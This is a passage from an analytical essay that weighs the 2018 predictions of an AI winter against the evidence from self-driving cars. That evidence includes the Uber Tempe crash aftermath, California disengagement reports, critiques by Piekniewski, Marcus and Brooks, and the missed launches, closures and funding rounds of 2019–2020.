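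Uber later ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. According to the NTSB, Uber reported that this version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and would have started braking more than 4 seconds ahead. This was Uber's own test, on a case its engineers knew well, and the new version combined many changes, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would have handled an unfamiliar situation. Still, it is some evidence that the technology could recognise a person with a bicycle at night.

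The crash is weak evidence for the stall claim, because one failure cannot show whether the technology was still improving. It supports the delay claim better, because a company whose cars could not yet handle a jaywalker was unlikely to be ready to remove the driver soon.

### Uber's testing after the crash

Uber stopped testing on public roads in all its locations the day after the crash. On 26 March, Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test in the state. Uber closed its Tempe operation, which had 40 cars and 254 vehicle operators, on 23 May. Arizona had not tightened its rules for other companies by the time the board issued its final report, so they could still test there as Uber had.

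Uber resumed testing on public roads on 20 December 2018, after a nine-month break. It had previously tested in several cities at up to 45 mph, but now kept to a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters, at no more than 25 mph and without passengers. Every car had two employees in it, and a new camera system alerted the driver and a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds.

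Uber also changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It removed the one-second pause and let the car brake hard even when it could not avoid a collision. It also raised the limit on how fast braking could build up from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed, so the car could reach the maximum permitted braking in about a third of a second. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on after Uber moved its own radars to a different frequency and the two companies agreed how to resolve conflicting brake commands. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, although driving at 25 mph did not test the new settings under the conditions of the crash.

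In May 2019, Uber told investigators that its new safety management system would take four or five years to implement fully. That November, it was still testing only on the Pittsburgh loop. It sold its self-driving division before the four or five years had passed.

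## The winter predictions of 2018 and the first replies

On 28 May 2018, ten weeks after the Tempe crash, the computer-vision researcher Filip Piekniewski predicted a new AI winter in a blog post that went viral, *AI winter is well on its way* (Piekniewski, 2018). He worked at Koh Young Research America, according to a June podcast interview, *Get ready for AI winter* (Data Science at Home, 2018). He argued that deep learning had stopped producing large improvements and that self-driving cars showed this most clearly. He wrote that a collapse would come, "perhaps sooner rather than later", but he gave no date and said he had no idea how deep the winter would be.

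Piekniewski accepted that AI still looked healthy from the outside. The field's main conference was oversold, and companies still filled their press releases with AI. He relied on less obvious signs, some much better evidence than others.

### Quieter researchers and OpenAI's chart

Piekniewski first pointed out that Andrew Ng, a former Baidu executive and one of deep learning's most enthusiastic promoters, was tweeting less. Ng had tweeted 0.80 times a day in 2016, 0.67 in 2017 and 0.26 in the first months of 2018, and Piekniewski thought he might be facing more scrutiny. But the same list gives 0.32 tweets a day for 2015, the year before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, so Ng had tweeted almost as rarely just before a boom.

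He also noted that Yann LeCun had moved from head of research at Facebook to chief AI scientist, and that well-known researchers were meeting officials in Canada and France, he believed to secure grants. From this he inferred that Google and Facebook were slowly losing interest. He added that DeepMind had shown nothing "breathtaking" since AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that was then seven months old. He called these signs "body language". They are very weak evidence, since researchers also change jobs and meet officials when their field is doing well.

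The argument about scale was more substantial. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), published twelve days earlier, reported that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase. Its main chart, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, measured each run in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that does a million billion calculations a second for a day.

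On that scale, AlexNet took about 0.006 units. Two later image networks, VGG and ResNet, took about 0.1 each, and Xception, a Google network, took 5. Xception used over 800 times as much computation as AlexNet and about 40 times as much as ResNet. Piekniewski said Xception was only slightly better than earlier networks at labelling ImageNet photographs. He concluded that a chart meant to show how well deep learning scales "indicates the exact opposite".

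The chart could not show that, because it plotted computing power but not accuracy. Piekniewski supplied the accuracy from his own knowledge of ImageNet, which was a poor test by then. He himself wrote that researchers had "effectively solved" it. Once networks label nearly every picture correctly, even a much better network can score only slightly higher. He would have needed results on a harder task to tell whether the method or the test was limiting the gains.

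OpenAI had looked at more than images and wrote that more computation seemed to lead predictably to better performance in many areas. Piekniewski granted that machine translation had improved somewhat. He discounted the game-playing programs because a simulator, unlike the real world, can generate as much practice as a program needs. He argued that extra computation achieves little without about ten times more data.

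This was Piekniewski's best point about scale. The constraint was real where people had to label every example by hand, but it applied less to networks that could learn from unlabelled text. OpenAI's appendix of important results that took little compute included a 2017 paper, "Attention Is All You Need", whose network took 0.089 units to train, slightly less than VGG. That paper, which Piekniewski did not mention, introduced the transformer, the design that OpenAI and others used to build the large language models of the following years.

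Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, raised a different doubt based on the same figures, asking how long such rapid growth in computation could continue. OpenAI agreed that cost would eventually limit it. Such a limit would be a reason to expect slower progress later, but it does not support the view that extra computation had already stopped helping.

### What the disengagement counts could show

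Piekniewski called self-driving vehicles by far the biggest blow to deep learning's reputation. He cited California's disengagement reports for 2017, in which Nvidia's cars could not drive ten miles without a disengagement. This was accurate, since the campaign group Consumer Watchdog (2018) listed 105 disengagements in 505 miles for Nvidia, or one every 4.8 miles. VentureBeat (2018) published an edited version of his post that changed the phrase to "Nvidia-equipped cars", which would include other companies' cars with Nvidia hardware. The figure came from two cars that Nvidia was testing itself.

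He used Nvidia's disengagement figure to argue against end-to-end driving, which the company had promoted. But Mercedes-Benz reported a disengagement every 1.3 miles and Bosch one every 2.4, and these totals don't identify which software was driving. Nvidia's figure shows that its two test cars needed constant supervision, but not that end-to-end learning was the reason.

In May, Piekniewski also claimed more broadly that progress had flattened across the industry. He had made this claim more cautiously in February, in *Autonomous vehicle safety myths and facts, 2018 update*. Waymo's cars had gone 5,127 miles per disengagement in 2016 and 5,596 in 2017, a 9% improvement. Piekniewski wrote that progress "appears to be plateauing", but that the trend rested on one or two data points and Cruise might be an exception.

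He thought the disengagement rate had plateaued because the remaining disengagements came from unusual situations that required common sense or better predictions of what other road users would do. In his view, only better AI would help with these, not better sensors. If he was right, the rate should have stayed roughly flat until someone found a new approach.

Disengagement rates at Waymo and Cruise fell sharply in 2018. Waymo (2019) reported one disengagement every 11,017 miles, about half the previous year's rate. Cruise went from one every 1,254 miles to one every 5,205, according to Axios' *By the numbers* (2019). Waymo's improvement came fairly close to the 60% a year that Andrew Moore had thought necessary.

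Piekniewski estimated a roughly hundredfold gap between the disengagement rate and the human crash rate. At Waymo's 2017 rate of improvement, closing it would take more than 50 years; at the 2018 rate, it would take about seven. Neither figure is a sensible forecast, because a single year of data changes the result so much. The 2017 data were no better evidence of a plateau than the 2018 data were of a recovery.

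The counts have other weaknesses:

- **Companies counted differently.** Waymo simulated each event afterwards and reported only failures and real threats to safety. It left out cases such as a driver taking over because the car was stuck behind a garbage truck, while other companies may have reported everything. The Robot Report noted complaints that California's definition was vague enough for companies to avoid reporting some events.
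- **Roads differed.** Cruise tested in San Francisco because the traffic there was difficult. The reports also left out Waymo's driverless cars in Arizona.
- **A disengagement is not a crash.** Nine companies reported 2,578 disengagements in 2016, and none led to an accident, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* (2017). But someone took over each time, so nobody knows how many would otherwise have ended in one.

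Piekniewski argued that even if only one in ten of Waymo's reported disengagements would have caused a crash, the cars would still crash about ten times as often as people. He admitted that the true proportion was unknown. A year later, in *Autonomous vehicle safety myths and facts, 2019 update*, he said he had used the comparison because it was the only one available.

The California DMV (2019), which collects the disengagement reports, warned against using them to compare companies or draw broad conclusions about the technology. Brad Templeton called disengagements "a messy statistic" in *What do California disengagement reports tell us?*. The reports are most useful for tracking one company that drives on similar roads and counts disengagements the same way each year. Read this way, the 2017 reports supported the delay claim well, because even the leading company still needed a human to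 step in for safety every few thousand miles. They were poor evidence that deep learning had stalled, because they measured the performance of the whole car and the next year's figures improved.

### The crash and the case against end-to-end driving

Piekniewski described the Uber crash as the biggest pin in the AI bubble. He was struck that, according to the preliminary report, the software had spent seconds trying to identify what was in front of the car when it should simply have avoided hitting it. He argued that a human driver reacts to an obstacle first and works out what it was afterwards.

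The NTSB later found that the car's software reset Herzberg's predicted path each time it relabeled her, which strengthened this criticism. But the fault was in the design of the whole system, and Uber corrected it without a new kind of AI.

His argument also seemed to favour end-to-end driving, since a single network does not have to label the object. Piekniewski conceded that this was in some ways the right approach, but he doubted that "a single person on Earth" still believed it could solve the problem. He acknowledged that he might be wrong.

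He objected that a network learns too little from each training example. A camera image contains many thousands of numbers, but the network's answer may be a single steering angle. Many patterns in the images will happen to match the steering, and the network can learn a coincidental one as easily as the shape of the road. He wanted networks to predict their entire sensor input along with the action, so they would have to learn much more about how the world behaves.

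The diagnosis was reasonable, and ChauffeurNet had a similar problem with misleading cues. But Waymo's researchers reduced the problem by changing the training, which suggests the weakness was less fundamental than Piekniewski thought.

He also cited Tesla, whose Autopilot driver-assistance system still couldn't stop at an intersection or recognise a traffic light. In February 2018 Musk had told investors that neural networks might seem to improve slowly and then suddenly become impressive. Piekniewski replied that he saw no such exponential progress in OpenAI's chart. The chart did show exponential growth in computing power, but that wasn't evidence for or against Musk's claim.

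### How late cars were supposed to cause a winter

The May post compared an AI winter to a stock-market crash but said little about how one would start. Piekniewski explained this in a follow-up on 6 June, when the first post had more than 100,000 views. Some readers thought he had meant that enthusiasm for AI was already fading. He replied that enthusiasm was still very high, because hype is a lagging indicator. In his account, people who have already invested keep praising the product while they look for someone to buy them out. New investors stop arriving, and the public hears of a crisis only after the last buyers have gone.

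Self-driving cars were central to his argument because he believed they were the main focus of AI investment and the application least likely to work. He predicted that each death caused by a self-driving car would halve the number of venture capitalists willing to invest in AI. SoftBank, however, had just backed Cruise, ten weeks after Herzberg's death.

The most common objection was that AI, unlike the expert systems of the 1980s, already made money. Piekniewski accepted that AI was useful for image search, speech recognition and perhaps surveillance, but said that a winter would still come if returns fell short of what investors had expected, however much AI was earning.

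This is correct, since a profitable company's shares can collapse if buyers had expected much higher profits. But the argument also depends on two claims that he did not establish. The first is that cars made up enough of AI investment for their failure to hurt the rest, and he gave no figures for this. The second is that investors would treat cars as a test of AI in general. A company that used deep learning to improve its search engine had no obvious reason to stop because a robotaxi was late. In 2019 *AI Winter Sets In*, an article from Ng's education company deeplearning.ai, still answered the prediction by pointing to AI's significant revenue.

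The idea of lagging hype also made the prediction hard to test. If oversold conferences and record investments are expected just before a crash, they can't count as evidence against the prediction. But Piekniewski also said that seed financing, the first money a startup raises, would dry up long before anyone officially recognised a winter, so a sustained rise in early investment would be evidence against him.

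Other critics complained that he had left out Waymo, the clear leader. He answered that its driverless cars ran in a quiet part of Phoenix, at no more than 25 mph, with a mobile signal good enough for staff to monitor them constantly. He wrote that Waymo could deploy a million "remote controlled" cars without proving anything about autonomy, because the service would lose a great deal of money. He expected Google to keep paying for another ten years unless one of the cars killed somebody.

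Piekniewski went here from saying that staff watched the cars to saying that staff controlled them, without evidence for the second claim. He also shifted from asking whether the cars could drive themselves to asking whether they could do so profitably. That was the right question for his theory of a winter, which depends on returns, but it has little bearing on whether deep learning had stalled. He was right to be cautious about Waymo's schedule, though. *Robocar Year in Review for 2018* (2018), on Templeton's blog, described the company's December opening as a "non-launch".

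### Marcus, Chollet and the limits of generalisation

Piekniewski recommended the work of Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University whose machine-learning startup Uber had bought. In January, two months before the crash, Marcus had published *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), which listed ten weaknesses of deep learning, including its need for huge amounts of data, its difficulty in telling causes from correlations, and how easily people could fool it. He thought many of these weaknesses arose because neural networks could interpolate between their training examples but often failed to extrapolate beyond them.

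He illustrated this with a 1997 experiment in which he trained small networks to repeat whatever number they received, using only even numbers written in binary, which always end in 0. The networks learned to repeat the numbers they had seen and some even numbers they had not. But when given 15, which is 1111 in binary, a network answered 14, which is 1110. It had never seen an example in which the last digit should be 1, so it copied the first three digits and left the last at 0. A child would have understood the rule, but adding more layers to the network did not correct the error.

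Those networks were tiny by 2018 standards, but Marcus had newer examples. When researchers added a distracting sentence to the passages that 16 reading systems used to answer questions, the systems' average accuracy fell from 75% to 36%. A program that played the video game Breakout failed when researchers changed the height of the paddle. The equivalent for a self-driving car would be a street scene unlike anything in its training data.

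Marcus concluded that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall", a weaker claim than saying it had stopped improving. He expected it to remain useful for recognising images and speech, but wanted researchers to combine it with symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules. The self-driving cars of 2018 already used roughly this combination, so their delays counted against the version that existed at the time as well as against deep learning alone.

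Marcus warned that if driverless cars proved unsafe at scale, or failed to reach full autonomy after so many promises, "the whole field of AI could be in for a sharp downturn" in popularity and funding. In his view, disappointed customers and investors would be enough to cause such a winter, even if deep learning did not stall.

Marcus also described an earlier disappointment, the assistant M, which Facebook launched in August 2015 and then scaled down drastically. Chatbots in general had not lived up to their publicity, but investors had not abandoned AI as a result. The example shows that one overhyped product could fail without ending support for the whole field, although a failure of self-driving cars might have done more damage because they had raised higher hopes. Marcus's greatest fear was that researchers would spend too long on one limited class of models and neglect riskier ideas.

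*The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) compared his list of complaints to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's critique from an earlier period of AI research, but noted that some of the complaints were new.

Both sceptics appealed to Geoffrey Hinton, one of the creators of AlexNet. Piekniewski wrote that Hinton had admitted the whole approach was probably a dead end. Marcus quoted Hinton more exactly, as telling Axios that he was "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation, the standard method for adjusting a network's weights. Axios paraphrased Hinton as suggesting that researchers would probably need entirely new methods. Hinton was worried about the dependence on labelled examples and did not predict a loss of funding.

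François Chollet, a Google researcher who wrote the popular deep learning software Keras, made the most direct statement that progress was slowing. Marcus quoted him as saying in December 2017 that deep learning had reached diminishing returns on most of the problems it had transformed, such as vision and speech. Diminishing returns would be expected on tasks that were already close to solved. In a later tweet, which Piekniewski quoted in *AI winter – update* at the end of October 2018, Chollet wrote that about a hundred times as many people were working on deep learning as in 2014, yet progress was the slowest in five years.

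Chollet knew the field well and had no obvious reason to understate its progress, but his view was one expert's impression, not based on measurements. He said that progress had slowed, which does not mean it had stopped, and concluded that it was time for something new.

### The press, and Ng's advice to pedestrians

On 3 July 2018 The Verge published an article by Russell Brandom that connected Marcus's argument to cars. Mind Matters' *Self-driving cars hit an unnoticed pothole* quoted it at length. Brandom described a study in which slight changes in the background between video frames led networks to label the same polar bear as a baboon, a mongoose or a weasel. He asked whether driving was an interpolation problem, which more data could solve, or required real generalisation. He argued that nearly every accident involves something unforeseen, so a car that couldn't generalise would meet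 each one as if for the first time, and strange accidents would keep happening however many miles the companies drove.

Marcus fairly summarized the evidence when he told Brandom that nobody yet knew which kind of problem driving was. Driving is easier than labelling polar bears in that a car can often avoid an object it can't identify, but unfamiliar situations were a greater worry when the car had to predict what people would do.

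Brandom used "AI winter" to mean a painful correction in expectations, which is much milder than the collapse of the late 1980s. This loose use of the term caused some of the disagreement in 2018. A correction in expectations for driverless cars was very likely by then, whatever happened to AI as a whole.

Other journalists drew different conclusions from the same facts. In August, Popular Science cited Piekniewski as a critic who thought deep learning had slowed, and quoted LeCun as saying that past winters came from people claiming things they couldn't deliver. In that quote, LeCun did not forecast another winter. In September, Axios' *A car that's better without a driver* (2018) agreed that deep learning could be "brittle" and linked to Brandom's article, but still concluded that real autonomy was within sight.

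Ng's answer in The Verge caused a separate argument. Ng, who sat on the board of the self-driving startup Drive.ai, thought many companies' cars could cope with someone on a pogo stick at a crosswalk, but not necessarily with someone bouncing down the middle of a highway. He said companies should work with governments to ask people to be "lawful and considerate", rather than build AI to handle the highway case.

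The roboticist Rodney Brooks attacked this in *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*. He refused to believe that Ng had said it and attributed the words to a "Professor Confused". Brooks wrote that companies had promised cars that would fit into existing streets and end traffic deaths, but now everyone on those streets would need training. If everyone's behaviour could be changed, he argued, governments could already prevent the 35,000 deaths a year on American roads without self-driving cars, but people still drove drunk despite laws against it.

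Brooks pointed out that driverless trains rely on barriers to keep people off the tracks, and he thought cities were more likely to confine driverless cars to certain areas than to accept unsafe ones. When readers objected that some driverless railways have open platforms, he replied that those usually had staff on the train or the platform. He still expected streets and habits to adapt to the cars, but over decades.

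Brooks passed over Ng's valid point that no driver can avoid every person who jumps out from behind a bus, and that all road users depend on one another to behave fairly predictably. But Brooks was right that Ng had lowered the target, because Ng had announced in an earlier article that self-driving cars were already here. Ng was one of the technology's main supporters, so his suggestion that pedestrians should make allowances for it was good evidence for the delay claim.

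The authors of 2018 agreed mainly on that claim, and differed a good deal on the other two.

| Author | Driverless cars would be late | Deep learning had stalled | AI funding would collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piekniewski | Yes | Yes | Yes, at an unknown date |
| Marcus | Thought it possible | Possibly near a wall | Possible if the cars disappointed |
| Chollet | Not discussed | Slowing | Not discussed |
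| Brandom, in The Verge | Probably, perhaps by decades | Might be unable to generalise well enough for driving | Reported fears of a correction |
| Popular Science | Yes | Reported critics' view that it had slowed | Raised as a possibility |
| Brooks, on bystanders | Yes, by decades | Agreed that AI had major unsolved problems | Not discussed |

### Piekniewski's October update

By the end of October, Piekniewski had much more evidence about self-driving cars. Musk had said in August that Tesla's coast-to-coast drive was no longer a priority. On 18 October Tesla removed its "full self-driving" option from the order page, saying it was confusing. The press reported that Waymo's cars had trouble merging onto freeways and turning left. Someone familiar with the company said a car could go a day without a human stepping in, but that "the edge cases are endless".

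The news about Cruise was worse for the industry's timetable. Current and former employees and executives told Reuters that Cruise's cars had difficulty telling whether objects were moving. A large launch in 2019 looked highly unlikely. "Nothing is on schedule," a source at General Motors said. Klaus Froehlich, a BMW board member, said everyone in the industry was increasingly nervous about wasting billions of dollars. These reports strongly supported the claim about delays and gave some support to Piekniewski's account of how investors would behave, at least those who had invested in cars.

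He offered less evidence about AI as a whole. He cited the closure of Rethink Robotics, Brooks's company, as a sign of how hard it was to make robots do anything new at a profit. He compared Karpathy's Software 2.0 to the computers of the 1980s that were supposed to program themselves, and expected it to fail in the same way. He acknowledged that the field's main conference had just sold out within minutes, which he again attributed to hype lagging behind reality.

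Some readers objected that research was still advancing. In June Piekniewski replied with a list of new papers on how fragile image networks were. In one, researchers collected fresh test pictures for a standard benchmark and found that networks were substantially less accurate on them. Another showed that changing a single pixel could make a network mislabel a picture. These were real faults, but the papers measured networks' reliability at one moment, so they could not show whether it was improving.

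His October examples came from games. OpenAI's program for the team game Dota 2 had won a match under rules that favoured the computer, then lost to humans once organisers lifted most of the restrictions. He also wrote that, as far as he knew, AI still couldn't solve Montezuma's Revenge, an old video game in which a player must explore for a long time before earning any points. On 1 November he corrected this, noting that OpenAI had solved the game with a program that earned rewards for reaching situations it could not predict. In January 2019 he added that Uber's AI laboratory had solved it too.

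Piekniewski openly corrected the error but did not change his conclusion. He said he did not care about games because the only problem worth solving in AI was Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks easy for people, such as seeing and moving around, are hard for machines. By that standard, almost no research result of 2018 could have been evidence against his claim that deep learning had stalled, and self-driving cars became the main test of it.

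## Missed deadlines, closures and sales among self-driving companies, 2019–2020

By the end of 2020, General Motors had missed its launch date, Ford had postponed its own, Tesla had no robotaxis, and Uber had agreed to hand its self-driving unit to a startup. Three other startups had closed or found a buyer. In 2019 and 2020, investors also committed more than $7 billion to other self-driving projects, and Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public. Companies retreated for different reasons, and unfinished technology was only one of them.

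### Lower expectations in 2018 and 2019

John Krafcik, Waymo's chief executive, was among the first to lower expectations. On 13 November 2018, a few weeks before Waymo opened its supervised service in Phoenix, he told a conference that driverless cars would not be everywhere for decades and would always have constraints, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Self-driving cars won't be the norm for decades* (2018). The following week, CNN (2018) quoted him as calling Level 5 "a somewhat unreasonable expectation" and reported that he thought it unnecessary because people so rarely drive from San Francisco to Chile. *Driverless Cars Stall*, a deeplearning.ai article, misdated the conference remarks to January 2019 and described them as setting the tone for a year of retrenchment. But Krafcik's remarks did not rule out the service Waymo had promised, which was a Level 4 taxi inside a mapped area.

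In April 2019, IndustryWeek quoted Jim Hackett, who had succeeded Mark Fields at Ford, as saying, "We overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles." Ford still planned its first self-driving car for 2021, but Hackett said its uses would be narrow and geo-fenced "because the problem is so complex". Ford's 2016 plan had also included a geo-fence, so he was mainly withdrawing the broader impression that Fields had given.

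At an investor event on 22 April, Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road within perhaps a year and three months, "but next year for sure", according to Inverse's *Tesla Autonomy Day*. He acknowledged that regulators would not have approved them everywhere. Owners would offer their cars through a ride-sharing app, and Tesla would keep 25% to 30% of the revenue, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk predicts Tesla will have "robotaxis" on the road next year*.

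Musk said that every car Tesla was making already had the hardware a robotaxi needed, and he expected more than a million such cars by mid-2020, Fortune (2019) reported. A software update would then turn these ordinary Teslas into robotaxis. The promise therefore depended mainly on how fast Tesla's software improved. At the end of 2020, Tesla had no robotaxis in service.

The startup Drive.ai closed in June 2019. It had run vans with safety drivers in Frisco and Arlington, Texas, and planned to remove the drivers by the end of 2021 (VentureBeat, 2019). Frisco did not renew its contract because of the cost, and Arlington asked for its service to end early. Apple bought Drive.ai's vehicles and hired some of its engineers. FreightWaves' *Self-driving start-up Drive.ai acquired by Apple* reported that Apple had probably paid less than the $77 million investors had put in, and that Drive.ai had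 been looking for a buyer since February. Drive.ai's immediate problem was a lack of paying customers. The technology probably made this worse, because a van that still needs a safety driver saves nothing on wages.

Cruise is the clearest case of a launch that failed for technical reasons. On 24 July, the Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that Cruise could not validate its cars' performance and safety in time to launch that year, according to Dan Ammann, the former General Motors president who ran the unit. Cruise had raised $7.25 billion, so it was not short of money, and the pandemic was still months away. Its cars had also been improving, judging by their 2018 disengagement rate. The most likely explanation is that General Motors had misjudged how much work remained.

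That same month, Bryan Salesky, who ran the self-driving company Argo AI, said that the "crazy things" a car encounters on the road are "not all that infrequent" and that the car has to handle all of them.

On 27 September 2019, Morgan Stanley cut its estimate of Waymo's value from $175 billion to $105 billion. Its analyst Brian Nowak wrote that the bank had underestimated how long safety drivers would stay in the cars, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Waymo valuation slashed on autonomous vehicle tech delays* (2019). A robotaxi with a paid driver costs more to run than an ordinary taxi, so the delay postponed any profit. Nowak remained optimistic about the long term.

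Both numbers were one bank's estimates, made before any outside investor had bought a stake in Waymo, and the cut partly corrected a 2018 estimate that had been far too high. Outside investors later paid much less. After their second round, in 2021, Waymo was worth a little over $30 billion, according to South China Morning Post's *Self-driving tech company Waymo adds US$2.5 billion to war chest*. Even the $126 billion valuation in Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026) is below Morgan Stanley's 2018 estimate.

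### Closures and sales in 2020

Starsky Robotics closed in March 2020. It was developing trucks that would drive themselves on highways, with a person steering them remotely over the last few miles. According to FreightWaves' *Starsky Robotics ends remote truck experiment, shuts down operations*, the company had run out of money at the end of January, too early for the pandemic to have been the cause.

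Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, Starsky's co-founder, gave several explanations. Trucking had been in recession for about 18 months, which hurt Starsky because it also ran an ordinary freight business that was losing money. The technology companies that went public in 2019 had dampened enthusiasm across the industry. Investors had lost interest when the breakthroughs they expected from AI did not appear. His farewell essay also criticised machine learning itself.

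Starsky had raised about $20 million, compared with about $298 million for TuSimple, another self-driving truck company. Seltz-Axmacher wrote that investors who lose interest in one company in a field generally lose interest in all of them. TuSimple's total is consistent with this, because it came from six rounds and much of it may have been raised before investors lost interest.

The pandemic then hit an industry with high costs and little revenue. Self-driving startups spent $1.6 million a month on average, four times as much as startups in financial technology or health care, according to a New York Times extract in Slashdot's *This Was Supposed to Be the Year Driverless Cars Went Mainstream* (2020). The shakeout began before the pandemic, according to the same extract.

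On 28 April 2020, Ford moved the launch of its self-driving service from 2021 to 2022, saying it needed time to learn how the pandemic had changed people's attitudes to shared vehicles. It had just lost $2 billion in one quarter and expected an operating loss of more than $5 billion in the next, according to Axios' *Ford's big year upended by coronavirus* (2020). Those losses were reason enough to wait a year, but Ford's explanation does not show whether the cars would otherwise have been ready in 2021.

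In May 2020, Cruise reportedly laid off nearly 8% of its staff to save money, though a spokesperson said the company still had "billions in the bank" and was focusing on engineering (Vanian, 2020, *Self-driving car companies hit the pandemic speed bump*).

Zoox, which was designing its own robotaxi from scratch, had hoped to build a fully driverless car by 2020. The pandemic delayed a pilot programme, and the company laid off about 100 of its 1,000 employees, CEP Research reported. On 26 June, Amazon announced that it was buying Zoox, without giving a price (Schuetz, 2020, *Amazon is buying self-driving vehicle startup Zoox*). S&P Global's *M&A* gave the reported price as $1.2 billion, not much more than the nearly $1 billion that Zoox had raised. Developing both a new vehicle and its software was expensive, and Zoox had no commercial service to help pay for it. Amazon kept Zoox's managers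 and ran it as a separate business, so the project continued.

Uber made the most prominent exit. In 2019, Toyota, the parts maker Denso and SoftBank's Vision Fund invested $1 billion in Uber's self-driving unit, according to Debevoise & Plimpton's *Debevoise Advises Toyota as an Investor in Uber’s Advanced Technologies Group* (2020). On 7 December 2020, Uber agreed to sell the unit to Aurora, a startup whose chief executive, Chris Urmson, had led Google's self-driving team. Uber also invested $400 million in Aurora and ended up with 26% of the company (Chapman and Hull, *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora*, 2020).

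The unit had been spending about $500 million a year and would have run out of money by the end of 2021. Uber wanted to be profitable in 2021, and investors including SoftBank had privately urged it to reconsider the project. These were financial reasons, but the spending would have been easier to defend if the cars had been close to earning money. Chapman and Hull also mentioned a damaging lawsuit from Waymo, Herzberg's death, and the industry's recognition that the technology would take much longer than expected.

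The sale also consolidated two teams, Uber's 1,200 specialists and Aurora's 600. Aurora (2020) said its first product would be a self-driving truck. This was a retreat to an easier problem, because long highway trips involve fewer surprises than city streets.

### Where investors put their money

Some companies raised large sums during the same two years. In July 2019, Volkswagen agreed to invest $2.6 billion in cash and assets in Argo. On 2 March 2020, Waymo (2020) announced $2.25 billion from its first outside funding round, which also included its parent company, Alphabet. The round kept growing after the pandemic began, reaching $3 billion in May, according to Waymo's *T. Rowe Price, Perry Creek Capital, Fidelity, and others join first round* (2020), and $3.2 billion by the end of July.

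Aurora had raised $530 million in 2019 (Crowe, 2020, *Uber sells self-driving unit to Aurora, ending a tumultuous era*). With the $1 billion for Uber's unit, these investments total about $7.3 billion, excluding Cruise's.

The table compares investors' or buyers' valuations of several of the companies. The later figure for Uber's unit comes from Reuters, as cited in Silicon Republic's *Uber sells autonomous car division to Aurora Technologies* (2020).

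| Company | Earlier value | Later value |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise | $11.5 billion (2018) | $19 billion (2019) |
| Aurora | $2.5 billion (2019) | $10 billion, including Uber's unit (2020) |
| Uber's unit | $7.25 billion (2019) | $4 billion (2020) |
| Zoox | $3.2 billion (2018) | $1.2 billion, reported price (2020) |
| Drive.ai | $200 million (peak) | Probably under $77 million (2019) |

Investors seem to have become more selective without leaving the field. Aurora's valuation rose by more than the addition of Uber's unit can explain, although these valuations were negotiated, not set by a stock market. Cruise's valuation rose before the company postponed its launch, so the increase can't show how investors reacted to a missed deadline. Waymo's funding round is better evidence because it followed the company's disappointing 2018 launch and Morgan Stanley's cut to its estimate of Waymo's value.

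### Driverless rides in Phoenix

On 8 October 2020, Waymo opened its fully driverless service to the public in the Phoenix area. A few hundred early riders had been taking trips without a safety driver since the summer of 2019, under nondisclosure agreements (Transport Topics, *Waymo Begins Fully Driverless Rides for All Arizona Customers*). Waymo said these trips made up only 5% to 10% of its rides in 2020 (Waymo, 2020). Existing customers could now ride without a safety driver and talk about it, and Waymo planned to admit new ones over the following weeks.

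Every ride would be driverless until later in the year, when Waymo planned to bring back some safety drivers to cover a larger area, once it had fitted barriers between the front and rear seats. The pandemic, which had given Ford a reason to wait, may therefore have led Waymo to run a larger share of its rides without safety drivers than it otherwise would have.

The service covered 50 square miles, according to Newser's *Waymo Launches Fully Driverless Ride Service* (2020), about a twelfth of the area Waymo had planned in 2017. Waymo's *Sharing our safety framework for fully autonomous operations* (2020) states that no human driver controls the cars, "either in the vehicle or remotely". If that is true, Piekniewski was wrong to call them "remote controlled". Waymo's description does not exclude remote assistance, in which staff advise a car that is stuck or cannot determine how to proceed,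 but do not drive it.

That October, Cruise also received permission to test cars in San Francisco with nobody inside, the journalist Robert Hackett reported in *Cruise CEO* (2020).

### Late cars and the stall claim

The events of these two years strongly support the delay claim. General Motors and Tesla had nothing like the services they had promised, and Ford abandoned its target date before the target year began. Waymo's driverless service counts partly against the claim, but it opened almost two years late and covered a small area with unusually easy roads.

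It is harder to conclude from these delays that progress in AI had stalled. The Economist came closest to making that case in October 2019, in an article that also ran in the Minnesota Star Tribune as *So where are all those driverless cars?* (2019). It treated the delays as a lesson in the limits of AI. Most people learn to drive in a few dozen hours, while Waymo's cars still fell short after more than 10 million miles. Like Marcus, The Economist worried about unfamiliar situations, such as the light aircraft that had landed on a busy road in Washington state that August. These weaknesses were real and help explain why the cars were late. But they reflect how capable the technology was in 2019, not how fast it was improving, and in the same article The Economist called recent progress in machine learning "transformative".

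Austin Russell, the chief executive of the lidar company Luminar, told Vanian in May 2020 that the industry had got its timelines wrong and severely underestimated its costs, but that progress had not stalled. He sold sensors to carmakers, so he had a reason to be optimistic. Waymo's record is better evidence of progress. Morgan Stanley lowered its valuation of the company in September 2019 because it had relied on safety drivers for so long, but by October 2020 Waymo was carrying the public without them.

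Even so, Waymo may have achieved this partly through better maps, sensors, hand-written rules and testing, so the Phoenix opening does not show how much deep learning itself had improved.

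## The arguments of 2019 and 2020 that late cars meant late AI

In May 2019 Rodney Brooks made the most precise argument of the period that late cars meant late AI. He argued that a machine as capable as a person must be able to drive, so human-level AI cannot arrive before self-driving cars do. He did not claim that deep learning had stalled. In March 2020 the founder of a failed trucking company argued that machine learning costs far more to improve as it gets better. In June 2020 The Economist used driving to illustrate the limits of AI in general. Of the three, only the trucking founder forecast a collapse in investment, and he meant investment in self-driving vehicles.

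### Brooks's lower-bound argument

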